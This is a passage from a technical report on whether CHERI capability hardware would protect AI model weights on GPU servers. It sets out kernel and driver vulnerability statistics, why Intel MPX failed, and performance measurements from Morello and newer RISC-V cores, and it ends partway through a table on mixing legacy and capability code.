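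Shaw (2026), in *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilities*, examined the public catalogue of more than 314,000 flaws and similarly concluded that CHERI's temporal safety needs to improve. Shaw works for Codasip, which designs CHERI processors. He used a language model to assign a type to entries that lacked one, and it occasionally invented a type. Faily, who studied the British defence trial, found that CHERI by default appeared to deal with only two of the ten most important types of weakness, a list headed by use after free.

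CHERI's own developers reported a higher figure for desktop software. *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2021) reports that CHERI would have "substantially mitigated" 73.8 per cent of past security advisories and patches for part of the KDE desktop. That wording is looser than Microsoft's test, and the analysis considered compartments as well as memory safety.

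### The errors that remain

Joly and Amar (2021), in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, a conference talk on the same research, describe what an attacker can still do. Out-of-bounds accesses fail, and so do attempts to alter a stored pointer. Learning where things are in memory no longer helps, because an attacker cannot turn an address into a pointer. Three kinds of error remain exploitable without further defences, although with more difficulty:

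- Temporal errors, such as use after free.
- Uninitialised memory, where a program reads whatever an earlier owner left behind.
- Type confusion, where a program treats one kind of object as another. Every pointer involved may be genuine, so the hardware has no reason to object.

The engineers demonstrated this on a web browser's JavaScript engine. They planted a bug that let a script keep using stack memory after the function that owned it had returned, and used it to run a command of their own. Watson and colleagues say this work influenced their decision to seal every pointer that controls which code runs next.

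Another demonstration used a real flaw in the engine, not a planted one. The engine's own memory allocator did not yet narrow the bounds for each object, so the flaw still allowed reads from neighbouring objects. Developers had fixed the allocator in a development version by the time of the talk. A GPU host would have the same problem wherever a program divides up large blocks of memory itself without setting new bounds.

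*FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these gaps by extending PICASSO's numbered pointers to the stack. Each function call that needs protection gets its own number, and the hardware rejects pointers with that number as soon as the function returns. FRESCO runs on an emulator and an FPGA, and its heap protection covers user programs. It does not prevent type confusion.

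### The 87 per cent

The larger figure comes from researchers who were promoting compartments, and who built theirs from Arm's memory tagging and pointer signing instead of CHERI. McKee, Giannaris and colleagues, in *Preventing Kernel Hacks with HAKC*, collected 567 Linux kernel flaws with severity scores of at least 7 out of 10. They then judged which of two protections would have stopped each one:

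| What would have stopped the flaw | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only memory safety | 193 | 34% |
| Only compartments | 229 | 40% |
| Either | 71 | 13% |
| Neither | 74 | 13% |

The first three rows add up to 87 per cent. Memory safety alone would have stopped 47 per cent, and compartments alone 53 per cent.

Shrobe (2023), one of the paper's authors, presented the total as "87% Protected" in *Compartmentalization and Privilege Management (CPM)*, slides for a DARPA programme. The figure has since been used to argue for CHERI. Edge (2025), in *CHERI with a Linux on top*, reports that Shaw cited it in a talk as an analysis of kernel bugs in 2022. The paper is from 2022, but the flaws it covers date from January 2015 to May 2021.

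The split between the two protections is less reliable than the total. McKee and colleagues sorted most flaws by keywords in their descriptions and read the patches only when a description was unclear. "Use-after-free" counted towards memory safety and "arbitrary code execution" towards compartments. Since buffer overflows are a common way to achieve arbitrary code execution, some memory errors were probably wrongly counted towards compartments. The conference slides by McKee and colleagues (2022) give different numbers again. They list 508 flaws, with 33 per cent for memory safety, 45 for compartments, 13 for either and 9 for neither.

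Even if the 87 per cent figure is right, a CHERI host could not yet reach it. The memory-safety share includes use-after-free errors, and stopping those requires revocation in the kernel. The compartment share depends on dividing the Linux kernel into compartments, which Shaw's team was only beginning to look at when he gave his talk.

### Kernel flaws, one at a time

Li, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah made a more careful count and applied it directly to CHERI. Their 2025 paper, *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, covers 338 flaws in Linux and 101 in FreeBSD. At least two people classified each flaw by its cause and its effect, because whether the hardware can catch a flaw depends on its effect.

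| What the flaw leads to | Flaws | Do capabilities stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 94 | Yes |
| Use of an invalid pointer, often null | 60 | Yes |
| Use after free | 113 | Only with revocation |
| Freeing the same memory twice | 14 | No |
| Reading uninitialised memory | 31 | No |
| Access that the kernel should have refused | 36 | No |
| Other departures from intended behaviour | 28 | No |
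| Hangs, panics and leaked resources | 62 | No |
| Hijacked control flow | 1 | No |

Capabilities would stop 61 per cent of these flaws with revocation and 35 per cent without it. Li and colleagues doubt that kernel revocation is practical yet, because sweeps would have to keep up with the kernel's very fast memory turnover. Linux, for example, allocates and frees memory for every network packet.

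The percentages need adjusting for weight theft. An invalid pointer usually crashes an ordinary kernel too, so CHERI adds little protection against such flaws. Hangs, panics and leaked resources seldom reveal any data. Excluding these 122 flaws leaves 317. Capabilities would stop 94 of them (30 per cent) without revocation and 207 (65 per cent) with it. This adjustment is rough, because a few invalid pointers lead to useful kernel data, but it suggests that a CHERI kernel without revocation would leave a weight thief with more than two thirds of the useful flaws.

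### The GPU driver

Many of the serious flaws are in drivers. McKee and colleagues found 301 of their 567 flaws in driver code, including closed drivers such as NVIDIA's. Li and colleagues separately examined 234 flaws in Linux device drivers, which earlier researchers had used to assess Rust. CHERI would stop 70 per cent of these with revocation and 38 per cent without it, compared with 84 per cent for Rust.

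These figures are a reasonable stand-in for a GPU driver, although the mix in NVIDIA's code could be different. The detailed results suggest how a recompiled driver would fare with each type of mistake:

| Cause in the driver | Flaws | Stopped by CHERI, with revocation | Stopped by CHERI, without | Stopped by Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input from a program or device | 44 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
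| Race conditions | 43 | 36 | 3 | 40 |
| Mistakes about when an object is freed | 51 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Missing permission checks | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Race conditions, in which two pieces of code interfere because they run at the same time, could be especially important in a GPU driver, which serves many programs at once while handling interrupts from the GPU. Most races in the sample led to use-after-free errors, so a CHERI driver without revocation would stop hardly any of them.

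A driver can also expose weights without misusing a pointer. If the GPU driver enters the wrong physical address in the GPU's page table, one program's GPU code may be able to read another's weights. CHERI would not catch this error, because the driver is allowed to write to that table and the CPU treats the address as an ordinary number. Rust would not catch it either, unless programmers had designed its types to rule it out.

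Bounds also protect less when the kernel sets them too wide. Drivers sometimes reach hardware through the kernel's map of all physical memory, and one FreeBSD macro returns a capability to that entire map. Li and colleagues found 401 uses of this macro in CheriBSD, and developers had narrowed the capability to a single page in 107 of them. In the other 294, a driver that miscalculated an address could access any physical memory, including the page cache and staging buffers on a GPU host.

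CHERI has an advantage over Rust because a mistake in Rust's unsafe code can let an attacker write anywhere in kernel memory, while a capability limits the damage to the memory within its bounds.

### A container flaw with no bad pointer

Capabilities would not stop attacks like CVE-2025-23266, a flaw that NVIDIA fixed in 2025 in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A privileged helper program on the host accepted settings from the container's image, and one of them could make the helper load a library that the attacker had supplied. The attacker's code then ran on the host with the helper's privileges.

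This attack requires no out-of-bounds memory access. The helper loads a library in the normal way, and the library's code receives valid capabilities like any other code. The runc flaw that Anthropic's models found also requires no out-of-bounds access, so recompiling either program for CHERI would not fix its flaw.

Compartments might reduce the damage if the helper loaded libraries into one that could not open files or start programs. But someone would have to decide in advance to restrict the helper's own libraries this way. Fixing the mistake, or running each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine, is a more direct remedy.

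### Speculative execution

The attack that leaked memory tags on the Pixel 8 exploited speculative execution, in which a processor does work early and may later discard it. Similar attacks can leak data. For example, a GPU driver might check that a user-supplied index is less than the length of a table before reading that entry. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass, it may read past the end of the table, and the attacker can recover the discarded value from traces the read left in the cache.

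CHERI should help with this example because the pointer to the table carries the table's length. Watson and colleagues explain that a processor can check a capability while it calculates the address, so that only an authorised address goes on to memory. A processor that also made this check during speculative execution would not read past the end of the table.

Whether a CHERI processor also applies its checks to work it later discards depends on the chip's designers, because the instruction set specifies only results that a program can see. In *FRESCO*, a load through a stale pointer cannot complete until an extra check succeeds, so the program never receives the value. But *FRESCO* excludes attacks on discarded work from its threat model, as earlier CHERI projects on large processors did.

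Mispredicted jumps are harder to deal with. The processor may briefly run the wrong kernel code with valid capabilities in its registers, perhaps including one to all of physical memory, so every speculative access is within bounds. Replacing separate processes with compartments could make this worse, because compartments share one set of page tables. Since version 7, the CHERI instruction set has included a register that identifies the current compartment, which helps chip designers resist such attacks. Researchers have also proposed extensions for safe speculation.

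The size of the weights gives them some protection against side channels. At an assumed rate of 10 kilobytes a second, leaking the 805 GB file of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about two and a half years, while leaking a 32-byte decryption key would take about 3 milliseconds. Side channels on a CHERI host therefore threaten the keys that protect the weights much more than the weights themselves.

### A crash instead of a theft

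When a capability check blocks an attack, the program usually still crashes. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a reliable crash counts as fixing a vulnerability. Whether it does depends on what the host's owner wants to protect.

Stopping a program when it attempts a forbidden read nearly always keeps the data secret. The read returns nothing, and the company loses some time while the program restarts and reloads the model.

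The crash may harm availability almost as much as the original attack. One faulty request could bring down an inference server, and a kernel crash takes down the entire host. In a training run across hundreds of GPUs, losing one host can stop the whole run and lose the work done since the last checkpoint.

A company worried about SL5 attackers should usually accept this exchange, because stolen weights, unlike lost work, cannot be recovered. However, Linux can save a copy of memory after a crash for debugging. The company needs to protect that copy, which may contain weights unless the operator excludes the pages that hold them. Restarting also loads the weights through host memory again, so an attacker with a foothold elsewhere could cause crashes to control when that happens.

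### Seven routes to the weights

The table sets out what CHERI would do about each of the main routes on a host that handles unencrypted weights.

| Route | Effect of memory safety | Effect of compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | Stops out-of-bounds access; stops use after reallocation where revocation exists | Limits what a successful attack can reach |
| Logic error | None | Can help if the faulty code has no capability to the weights |
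| Stolen credentials | None, because the request looks legitimate | Little |
| Insider with permission to read the weights | None | Little; the insider may control how the compartments are set up |
| Tampered update | None; malicious code can obey every bound | Can confine a bad library, but not a bad kernel or bad firmware |
| Speculative side channel | Makes leaked addresses useless; may block some leaks of data | Uncertain, and possibly harmful if compartments replace processes |
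| Physical access | None against reading the memory bus | None |

Physical attackers can also target the capability checks by disturbing a chip's voltage or clock, which can make it skip an instruction or calculate a wrong result. *CHERI under Fault Injection* uses emulation to study how CHERI behaves under such faults. The Morello proof does not cover these faults.

CHERI may do better than the table suggests because attackers often need several flaws in a row. Shaw argues that CHERI would have stopped an elaborate iPhone attack analysed by the security company Kaspersky at the first exploit. If capabilities stop 61 per cent of kernel flaws, a chain of three randomly chosen flaws would work about 6 per cent of the time.

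Capable attackers with a large stock of flaws would build their exploit chain from the ones that capabilities miss, such as logic errors. CHERI would leave them fewer usable flaws and slow their work, and it would probably stop weaker attackers altogether. How much it would hinder an SL5 operation depends on how many logic errors and use-after-free flaws the attackers already know of.

### Evidence that would settle the size of the benefit

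The easiest test would use NVIDIA's security bulletins, which list a type for each driver flaw. Researchers could apply the Utah method to every flaw from 2025 and 2026, with two people judging each one. They would count how many flaws a recompiled driver would stop without revocation, only with revocation, or not at all. The published types alone would be too vague. For example, "Improper input validation" covered 83 flaws in the Utah sample, of which CHERI would stop 69 and miss 14. Outsiders can study the patches for NVIDIA's open kernel modules, but only NVIDIA can do this for its closed libraries.

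The result would also show where to spend money. If most of the serious flaws are use after free, working kernel revocation would help more than a faster CHERI processor. If most are out-of-bounds accesses, current designs would already be useful.

Somebody also needs to build kernel revocation and run a GPU driver with it. CheriBSD's Panfrost driver would be a natural choice. Researchers could reintroduce flaws that Panfrost's developers have fixed, attack the driver with and without revocation, and measure the slowdown. This would show whether a real driver comes closer to 30 or to 65 per cent.

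Neither test would show how often thieves would use a software flaw. AI companies could help estimate this by pooling anonymous records of intrusions, sorted by the routes in the table. If memory errors played a part in only a quarter of serious attempts, even perfect memory safety could stop no more than a quarter of them. But most recorded attempts would probably come from attackers well below SL5, and a state that found passwords and insiders well guarded might use software flaws more often than those attackers did.

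## Speed, memory and silicon costs, and the lesson of Intel MPX

A defence that stops many attacks is no use if companies leave it off because it is too slow. Intel had this problem with Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), a set of instructions that checked pointer bounds in C and C++ programs. Intel announced MPX in 2013 and started selling processors with it in late 2015, but by 2020 the GCC compiler, Linux and Intel itself had all dropped it. Anyone proposing to try hardware bounds checking again has to explain why it would go better.

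### How MPX worked

With MPX, a pointer remained an ordinary 64-bit number and its bounds were stored separately. The processor had four extra 128-bit registers, each holding a lower and an upper limit. One new instruction created the bounds when the program allocated an object. The compiler inserted two more instructions before each memory access to compare the address with the lower and upper limits. A failed comparison caused an exception.

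Four registers fill up quickly, so most bounds were kept in memory, in tables that resembled page tables. Whenever a program saved a pointer, a separate instruction saved its bounds. The processor used the address where the pointer was stored to find the right table through a directory, then wrote a 32-byte entry, so an 8-byte pointer could take up 40 bytes with its bounds. Fetching the bounds again took roughly three register moves, three shifts and two memory loads, according to *Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2017). Linux also had to create each table the first time a program needed it.

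Each entry also held a copy of the pointer, which let protected and unprotected code run together. A library compiled without MPX could change a pointer in memory without updating the tables. When protected code later loaded that pointer, the copy no longer matched, and the processor gave the pointer unlimited bounds. Old libraries kept working, but the pointers they changed had no protection. One video encoder in the tests obtained all its heap memory through a function that the MPX libraries did not cover, so every object it allocated had unlimited bounds and no protection from MPX.

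### Why MPX failed

Oleksenko and colleagues tested MPX on 38 programs from three benchmark collections, using an Intel Xeon and compiling with Intel's compiler and GCC. With MPX, the programs took about 50 per cent longer on average, and the worst took four times as long. They used 2.1 times as much memory with Intel's compiler and 1.9 times as much with GCC. AddressSanitizer, a debugging tool that does its checks entirely in software, was as fast as MPX compiled with Intel's compiler and faster than MPX compiled with GCC. It used more memory and missed some errors that MPX caught, but MPX is hard to recommend when it runs no faster than a software tool.

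Some of the slowness was specific to the first chip. Many of the checks needed an address calculation that only one of the processor's execution units could do, so they had to wait for one another. The researchers speculated that a better chip might bring the slowdown below 20 per cent, but said they had no hard proof.

MPX's design could also cause errors in multithreaded programs, because it stored a pointer and its bounds in different places and a program loaded them in two steps. Suppose one thread loads a pointer to object A, and before it loads the bounds, a second thread replaces the stored pointer and bounds with those of object B. The first thread now has A's address with B's bounds, so a correct program may crash, and an overflow from A into B may pass the check. The team wrote a program that did this, and it failed with both compilers, although none of the standard benchmarks did.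 Locking every such pair of operations would prevent the fault but make MPX even slower.

Between 8 and 13 per cent of the programs did not run correctly without substantial changes, mostly because MPX enforced limits on individual fields that ordinary C code often ignores. In a test suite, 41 of 64 simulated attacks succeeded against a program that GCC had protected with its default settings, and none did after the team corrected the settings. MPX also did not protect against use after free.

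GCC's developers removed support for MPX in version 9, released in May 2019, and the Linux developers removed it in version 5.6, released in March 2020. Intel's manuals list MPX as removed from processors from 2019 onwards.

### Where CHERI differs

| | Intel MPX | CHERI, with every pointer a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bounds are | In four registers and in separate tables | Inside the 128-bit pointer |
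| What does the checking | Extra instructions from the compiler | Every load and store |
| Two threads using one pointer | The pointer and its bounds can come apart | The pointer, bounds and tag move as one unit |
| Code compiled without protection | Runs, but its pointers lose their bounds | Cannot be linked in; needs recompiling |
| Use after free | No protection | Revocation, for user programs on CheriBSD |
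| Who acted first | Intel, in ordinary processors | Researchers and governments, with a prototype |

The first three rows are strong evidence that CHERI would not repeat MPX's main technical failures. The fourth row shows a tradeoff between ease of adoption and protection. Intel made MPX easy to adopt, and MPX programs even ran on older processors, which ignored the new instructions, but its protection had many gaps. For fully converted programs, CHERI's designers chose stronger protection that is harder to adopt.

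The last row should worry CHERI's supporters. UKRI's evaluators blamed a deadlock for the lack of CHERI chips. Intel broke that kind of deadlock on its own when it shipped MPX in ordinary processors, with support in GCC and Linux, but the feature still failed. Getting a chip into production is therefore not enough. The first commercial version also has to be fast enough that people leave the protection on, because there may be no second version. Oleksenko and colleagues put the limit for adoption at a slowdown of 10 to 20 per cent.

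### Morello's slowdown and its causes

Arm had 12 months to add capabilities to its existing Neoverse N1 core, and the result has some known flaws. In Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, Cambridge and Arm engineers tried to separate these flaws from the costs that any CHERI processor would have. They ran Morello's design on an FPGA, where they could alter it, and compared protected programs with ordinary ones on the same design:

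| Configuration | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as built | 28.0% |
| Software works around the branch predictor | 15.0% |
| Also with a fix for delayed stores | 7.4% |
| Also with longer store queues | 5.7% |
| Model of a well-tuned future chip | 1.8% to 3.0% |

The biggest flaw is in Morello's branch prediction. The processor can predict the address of the next instruction but not the bounds of the capability that holds the address, so it often has to wait for the bounds, particularly when one library calls another. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023), an independent study, also found that calls into shared libraries were much slower with capabilities, while many basic operations ran at the same speed. The Cambridge workaround uses ordinary jumps, which removes most of the delay but also some of the protection, so it is useful only for measurement.

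The second flaw comes from hardware that helps with revocation. Before Morello can store a capability, it must check whether the memory page accepts one, and the N1 core has no efficient way to do this. Newer Arm cores do this more efficiently because memory tagging has a similar requirement. Finally, Arm sized the queue of pending stores for 64-bit pointers, so a pair of capabilities takes two entries instead of one.

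For the last row, the team compiled ordinary programs with every pointer padded to 128 bits and left the capability hardware unused. This isolates the overhead of larger pointers, which they consider the main unavoidable one. The estimate probably misses some of that overhead, because some pointers, such as those that functions save on the stack, stayed at 64 bits.

The choice of programs also favours CHERI a little. The average covers seven of the 12 programs in the SPECint 2006 suite, run on a reduced input because the FPGA was so slow that one pass took about a week. One missing program is mcf, a vehicle-scheduling benchmark, which needed unofficial patches and extra padding for its larger pointers. The team also linked the programs so that they made few calls between libraries, which Morello handles poorly. The 5.7 per cent was measured on an improved design, so it is better evidence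 than the MPX researchers had for their 20 per cent, but the 2 to 3 per cent that CHERI's advocates often quote is still a projection.

### What independent tests found

Sun, Singer and Wang (2025), in *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, ran 20 programs on a real Morello board. Their results vary far more than the Cambridge averages suggest:

| Program | Loads that fetch a capability | Extra time | Extra time with the branch workaround |
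|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA.cpp, generating text on the CPU | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| deepsjeng, a game-tree search | 28% | 17% | 9% |
| leela, a Go program | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| SQLite, a database | 50% | 61% | 55% |
| omnetpp, a network simulator | 61% | 87% | 74% |
| xalancbmk, an XML converter | 81% | 104% | 45% |
| QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter | 57% | 166% | Not measured |

The abstract says the slowest case took 1.65 times as long, but in the detailed figures QuickJS took 2.66 times as long. Its workload is unusually memory-intensive because it ran more than 18,000 small scripts one after another, creating and destroying objects for each.

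The second column explains much of the pattern. LLaMA.cpp mostly reads long arrays of numbers, so it seldom loads a pointer. The matrix multiplication test from the same package ran about 1 per cent faster with capabilities. Programs that follow pointers from one small object to the next slow down the most.

The workaround removes only one of Morello's three known flaws, so the last column still overstates the slowdown on a good chip. In the Cambridge tests, fixing the other two cut the remaining slowdown from 15.0 to 5.7 per cent. If SQLite improved in the same proportion, its slowdown would fall from 55 to about 21 per cent. This crude estimate suggests that the slowdown for pointer-heavy programs on a tuned chip would still be well above the 2 to 3 per cent average.

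*Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Technical University of Munich, reached similar conclusions with databases. LevelDB, which keeps recent data in a structure full of pointers, slowed by 53 per cent with its data in memory and 48 per cent with its data on disk. Redis slowed by only 5 per cent. Memory tagging on an Ampere server slowed the databases tested by about 10 per cent.

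The Munich team found no measurable slowdown in SQLite, whereas Sun and colleagues found it 61 per cent slower. The difference is probably in the tests. Sun and colleagues used a program that keeps SQLite itself busy, while the Munich team used a transaction test written in Python, which does plenty of other work. The measured slowdown therefore depends on how much of the total time SQLite accounts for.

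Interpreters are the most worrying case for AI hosts, which run so much Python. *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) describes work on MicroPython, a small version of the language, on Morello. Even after several settings tuned for 8-byte pointers were corrected, the benchmarks took 1.4 to 2.0 times as long with capabilities. The number of instructions rose by only 7 to 32 per cent, and the paper attributes much of the slowdown to the compiler. It also points out that a correct port can still be unacceptably slow, so counting changed lines of code underestimates the work of porting.

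### Codasip's X730 and the CVA6

Two newer RISC-V designs had more time for tuning. Codasip can build one core with or without CHERI, which allows a cleaner comparison than Morello did. Edge reports the company's own figures, from its employee Shaw, for the CHERI version, the X730. It takes less than 5 per cent more silicon, reaches the same clock speed, and runs protected code less than 5 per cent slower, with 3.8 per cent due to the CHERI instructions.

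*CHERI performance* (Shaw, 2026), a set of slides, covers later tests of the X730 on an FPGA at 100 MHz. One checksum benchmark ran slower because the protected version loaded a pointer to its lookup table from memory, whereas ordinary code calculated the address directly. Codasip was working on a compiler change to reduce this slowdown. Its engineers also rewrote common text-handling functions, and the one that measures string length ran six times as fast on long strings. Such gains have little to do with capabilities, and they show that current measurements of CHERI also include slowdowns from untuned software.

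Shaw also ran mcf, the program missing from Cambridge's average. Sun and colleagues could not include it either, because it caused a capability exception on Morello. On the X730, capabilities made up 55 per cent of mcf's loads and 76 per cent of its stores, so a fair average should include it.

The other design is CVA6, an open-source core that Capabilities Limited has adapted. Slides from the CHERI Alliance (2026) describe a version that can start two instructions at once. It completes 1.09 instructions per clock cycle without CHERI and 1.02 with it, so the same number of instructions takes about 7 per cent longer with CHERI. Protected programs also usually need somewhat more instructions. The designers saved space by including only one unit for capability operations, which also shares its place with branches. They see ways to reduce the slowdown. The slides also report that benchmarks needed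 31 per cent fewer cycles, but that gain comes from the second instruction slot and a new cache.

Neither core resembles a server processor. The X730 executes instructions in order, at most two at a time, according to the CHERI Alliance's *X730* (2026). Server cores reorder instructions and start several at once, which can hide some delays and may introduce others.

### Larger pointers, tags and silicon

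CHERI's main lasting overhead comes from its pointers, called capabilities, which are twice as long as ordinary ones. Caches move data in lines of 64 bytes, which hold eight ordinary pointers or four capabilities. In a linked list where each item holds an 8-byte number and pointers to the next and previous items, an item takes 24 bytes with ordinary pointers. With capabilities it takes 40, which alignment rounds up to 48, so only half as many items fit in the cache. Capabilities Limited is considering 128-byte cache lines to see whether they help.

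How much memory CHERI adds to a whole program depends on how many pointers the program's data contains. The Munich team measured increases of up to 66 per cent for Redis and LevelDB, but almost none for SQLite and a graph database, both of which use numbers instead of pointers for most of their links. Model weights are an extreme case, because one pointer can cover gigabytes. Doubling the size of the pointer to a 217 GB share of a model adds 8 bytes.

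The tags for a host with 1 TiB of memory would take 8 GiB, whatever the memory contained. Writing tags can also slow down programs whose threads share pointers. When several threads pass work through a lock-free queue, each update to a pointer makes the other processor cores fetch that cache line again. In the Munich tests, such a queue took up to 9.6 times as long with capabilities, but 2.5 times as long when more threads competed for it.

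The silicon cost is small for large chips. On Morello, capabilities added less than 6 per cent to the area of the cores and their caches. This figure slightly understates the addition, because the ordinary N1 core used for comparison also contains circuits for 32-bit programs, which Morello leaves out. The percentage is much larger for a very small core. In *Memory safety features impact on Ibex based processor area*, adding CHERIoT made a tiny microcontroller core 57 per cent larger but the complete security chip around it only about 1 per cent larger. On a GPU server, where the GPUs cost far more than the CPUs, 5 per cent more area in the CPU cores would hardly affect the price. Designing and checking the processor costs much more than the extra silicon. Codasip spent over 40 person-years verifying the X730 alone.

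### What a slower host would do to a GPU server

Because the GPUs do most of the computation, a host that runs 15 per cent slower slows the server by less than 15 per cent. The slowdown matters only when the GPUs have to wait for the host. If the host accounts for a fraction *f* of the time in a training step, and capabilities slow the host by a fraction *s*, the step takes longer by a fraction *f* × *s*.

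Suppose a step takes one second, with 0.9 seconds of GPU work followed by 0.1 seconds of host work. If capabilities slow the host by 15 per cent, its part takes 0.115 seconds and the whole step takes 1.5 per cent longer. In a cluster of 504 GPUs, that is equivalent to losing about seven GPUs. Training software usually tries to avoid the wait by preparing the next batch of data while the GPUs process the current one. If all the host's work overlaps in this way, the step takes 0.9 seconds with or without capabilities. The host's work would have to take more than nine times as long to delay the GPUs.

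The 10 per cent share is an assumption to show the arithmetic. Other values give:

| Host's share of the step, with no overlap | Host 5% slower | Host 15% slower | Host 60% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 18% |

For an efficient training run, even a bad slowdown on the host would be tolerable. The loss in the bottom right corner is serious, and it might apply to an inference server that is short of CPU time. Host slowdowns probably affect inference more than training because the server has to decide which requests to run next between steps that may last only milliseconds. Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPEC CPU2026* that CPU speed increasingly affects the efficiency of whole systems, including those where accelerators do the AI work.

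The slowdown would also differ between the host's own tasks. Nobody has measured those tasks on a CHERI server, but the tests on Morello include rough equivalents:

| Host task | Nearest test on Morello | Time compared with ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights between buffers | Large memory copies | About the same |
| Running Python | MicroPython | 1.4 to 2.0 times |
| Parsing users' requests | xalancbmk | 2.0 times |
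| Scheduling requests | omnetpp | 1.9 times |
| Passing work between threads | Lock-free queue | 2.5 to 9.6 times |

So the tasks that handle the most data, such as loading or saving a model, would hardly slow down. Tasks that manage many small objects would slow down more. The GPU driver is probably among them, because it keeps records of every buffer, program and queue, but these studies measured user programs, not kernels. Revocation also slows programs that free memory quickly, and the Cambridge figures don't include that slowdown.

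### A benchmark that would settle the cost

AI companies could measure half of the formula now, without CHERI hardware. They could lower the clock speed of the CPUs in an existing GPU server by 13 per cent, so that the host's calculations take about 15 per cent longer, and record the effect on training steps and response times. If throughput barely changes, the slowdown from a capability host would probably be negligible for that workload. The test is imperfect because a slower clock leaves main memory at full speed, whereas capabilities put extra pressure on the caches and memory.

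A second test could cover that gap. Cambridge's method of padding pointers to 128 bits works on ordinary Arm processors in principle, so researchers could build the Python interpreter, PyTorch and an inference server this way and run them on a current Arm server with GPUs. NVIDIA would have to supply padded versions of its closed libraries, or the test would need a thin layer to convert pointers passed to and from them.

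The decisive comparison needs a server-class core that can run with capabilities on or off, an option Codasip already gives customers of the smaller X730. The core should run one large training job and one busy inference service, with revocation on and a capability-protected GPU driver in the kernel. Researchers should report tokens per second, the latency of the slowest 1 per cent of responses and peak host memory, rather than a SPEC average. If both workloads lost less than 2 per cent of throughput, speed would be a weak argument against CHERI. Judging by MPX, operators would be likely to turn the protection off if inference lost more than 10 per cent.

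## Full and partial use of capabilities on one machine

A company that bought CHERI servers could not rebuild all its software at once. Some of it would use ordinary pointers for years, partly because only the vendor can recompile a closed library. A suitable CHERI processor can run this old code alongside code rebuilt to use capabilities. But the old code gains little protection just from running on such a processor, and in some arrangements it weakens the protection of the rebuilt code around it.

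### Integer mode and the default data capability

In purecap (short for pure-capability) code, every pointer is a capability. In hybrid code, most pointers are ordinary 64-bit addresses and only selected ones are capabilities. The processor has an integer mode for ordinary pointers. The program doesn't supply a capability in this mode, so the processor checks every load and store against the default data capability, which it keeps in a special register. When old code reads address 5,000, the processor checks whether the default capability covers that address and permits reading. Another register limits which code the program can run.

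The default capability normally covers the whole virtual address space, so it permits everything that the page tables permit. Software can narrow it. *Two Stories for "What is CHERI?"*, a 2023 blog post, gives the example of a program that allocates two small blocks and narrows the default capability to the first. Ordinary pointers to the first block still work, but reading the second block through one causes an exception. The same capability applies to every ordinary pointer in the program, so if it covers both blocks, an overflow from one into the other succeeds.

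Purecap programs on CheriBSD have an empty default capability, so an instruction that uses an ordinary pointer fails (Davis, *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*, 2026). Davis works on CheriBSD at Capabilities Limited.

Morello has integer mode, but future CHERI chips may not have it. *CHERI standardisation* (Kurd, 2025) describes RISC-V's base version of CHERI as a purecap machine, with no default capability and no switch between modes. RISC-V's draft specification has a separate hybrid extension for compatibility with ordinary code. A chip without this extension could not run old binaries, so a company that depends on a closed library would need to check for it before buying.

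### Four mixtures

| Mixture | Example | What an error in the old part can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Old program on a purecap kernel | The Java virtual machine on CheriBSD | All of that program's memory |
| Purecap program on a hybrid kernel | Morello Linux | All host memory, because the old part is the kernel |
| Old program with a few pointers marked as capabilities | The first tcpdump experiment | All of that program's memory, including the buffers that the capabilities point to |
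| Old code confined by a narrower default capability | Mostly research | The region it has been given, plus anything it can reach through other capabilities |

An old program on a purecap kernel is no safer from its own mistakes. An attacker who exploits an overflow in an old inference server, for example, can still read its copy of the weights. However, the kernel is harder to exploit for an attacker elsewhere on the host. The kernel has to make capabilities from the integer addresses that old programs pass to it, and Davis says CheriBSD's developers added over 100 functions to help with this. When a program asks to send 100 bytes, the kernel can make a capability for exactly those 100 bytes, but the length comes from the program, so a wrong length gives wrong bounds.

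When a purecap inference server runs on a hybrid kernel, an overflow inside the server fails, but an error in the kernel can still expose the page cache and the staging buffers. The server also gets some protection when it calls the kernel, because it passes a capability and not just an address. If a faulty program asks the kernel to write 8 KB into a 4 KB buffer, the kernel's copy fails.

Marking selected pointers as capabilities protects only against misuse of those pointers. Any other function in the program can still reach the same memory through an ordinary pointer. Edge reports that Shaw, whose team at Codasip is porting Linux, advised against mixing the two kinds of pointer in one program.

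Confinement is the most interesting case for closed software. A small piece of trusted code narrows the default capability before calling the old library and restores it afterwards. The library cannot widen the default capability as long as the trusted code leaves no wider one in a register or in memory the library can read. On CheriBSD, the kernel derives an old program's pointers from the current thread's default capability, so the library shouldn't be able to bypass the limit by asking the kernel to read other memory for it. The library could still open files or start programs unless something else prevented it.

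### One old library in a 64 GB process

Suppose an inference server has 64 GB of memory mapped, including a 20 GB staging buffer full of weights. Its developers have recompiled everything as pure-capability code except one closed-source library. The two kinds of code pass pointers differently, so the developers write a wrapper that switches modes and converts the pointers at each call. They leave the library's default capability covering the whole address space, which is the easiest setting.

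An attacker then finds an overflow in a 4,096-byte buffer that the library manages. In recompiled code, the overflow could not reach beyond the buffer. In the library, an attacker who can choose the address can reach all 64 GB, about 16 million times as much, except where the page tables forbid it. The attacker can also reach any memory that the process maps later.

Tags stop the attacker from forging capabilities for the recompiled code. But the attacker can still read the weights directly and change plain numbers that that code trusts, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator.

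| Arrangement | Memory within reach of the error | Share of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Library recompiled, with proper bounds | 4 KB | Almost none |
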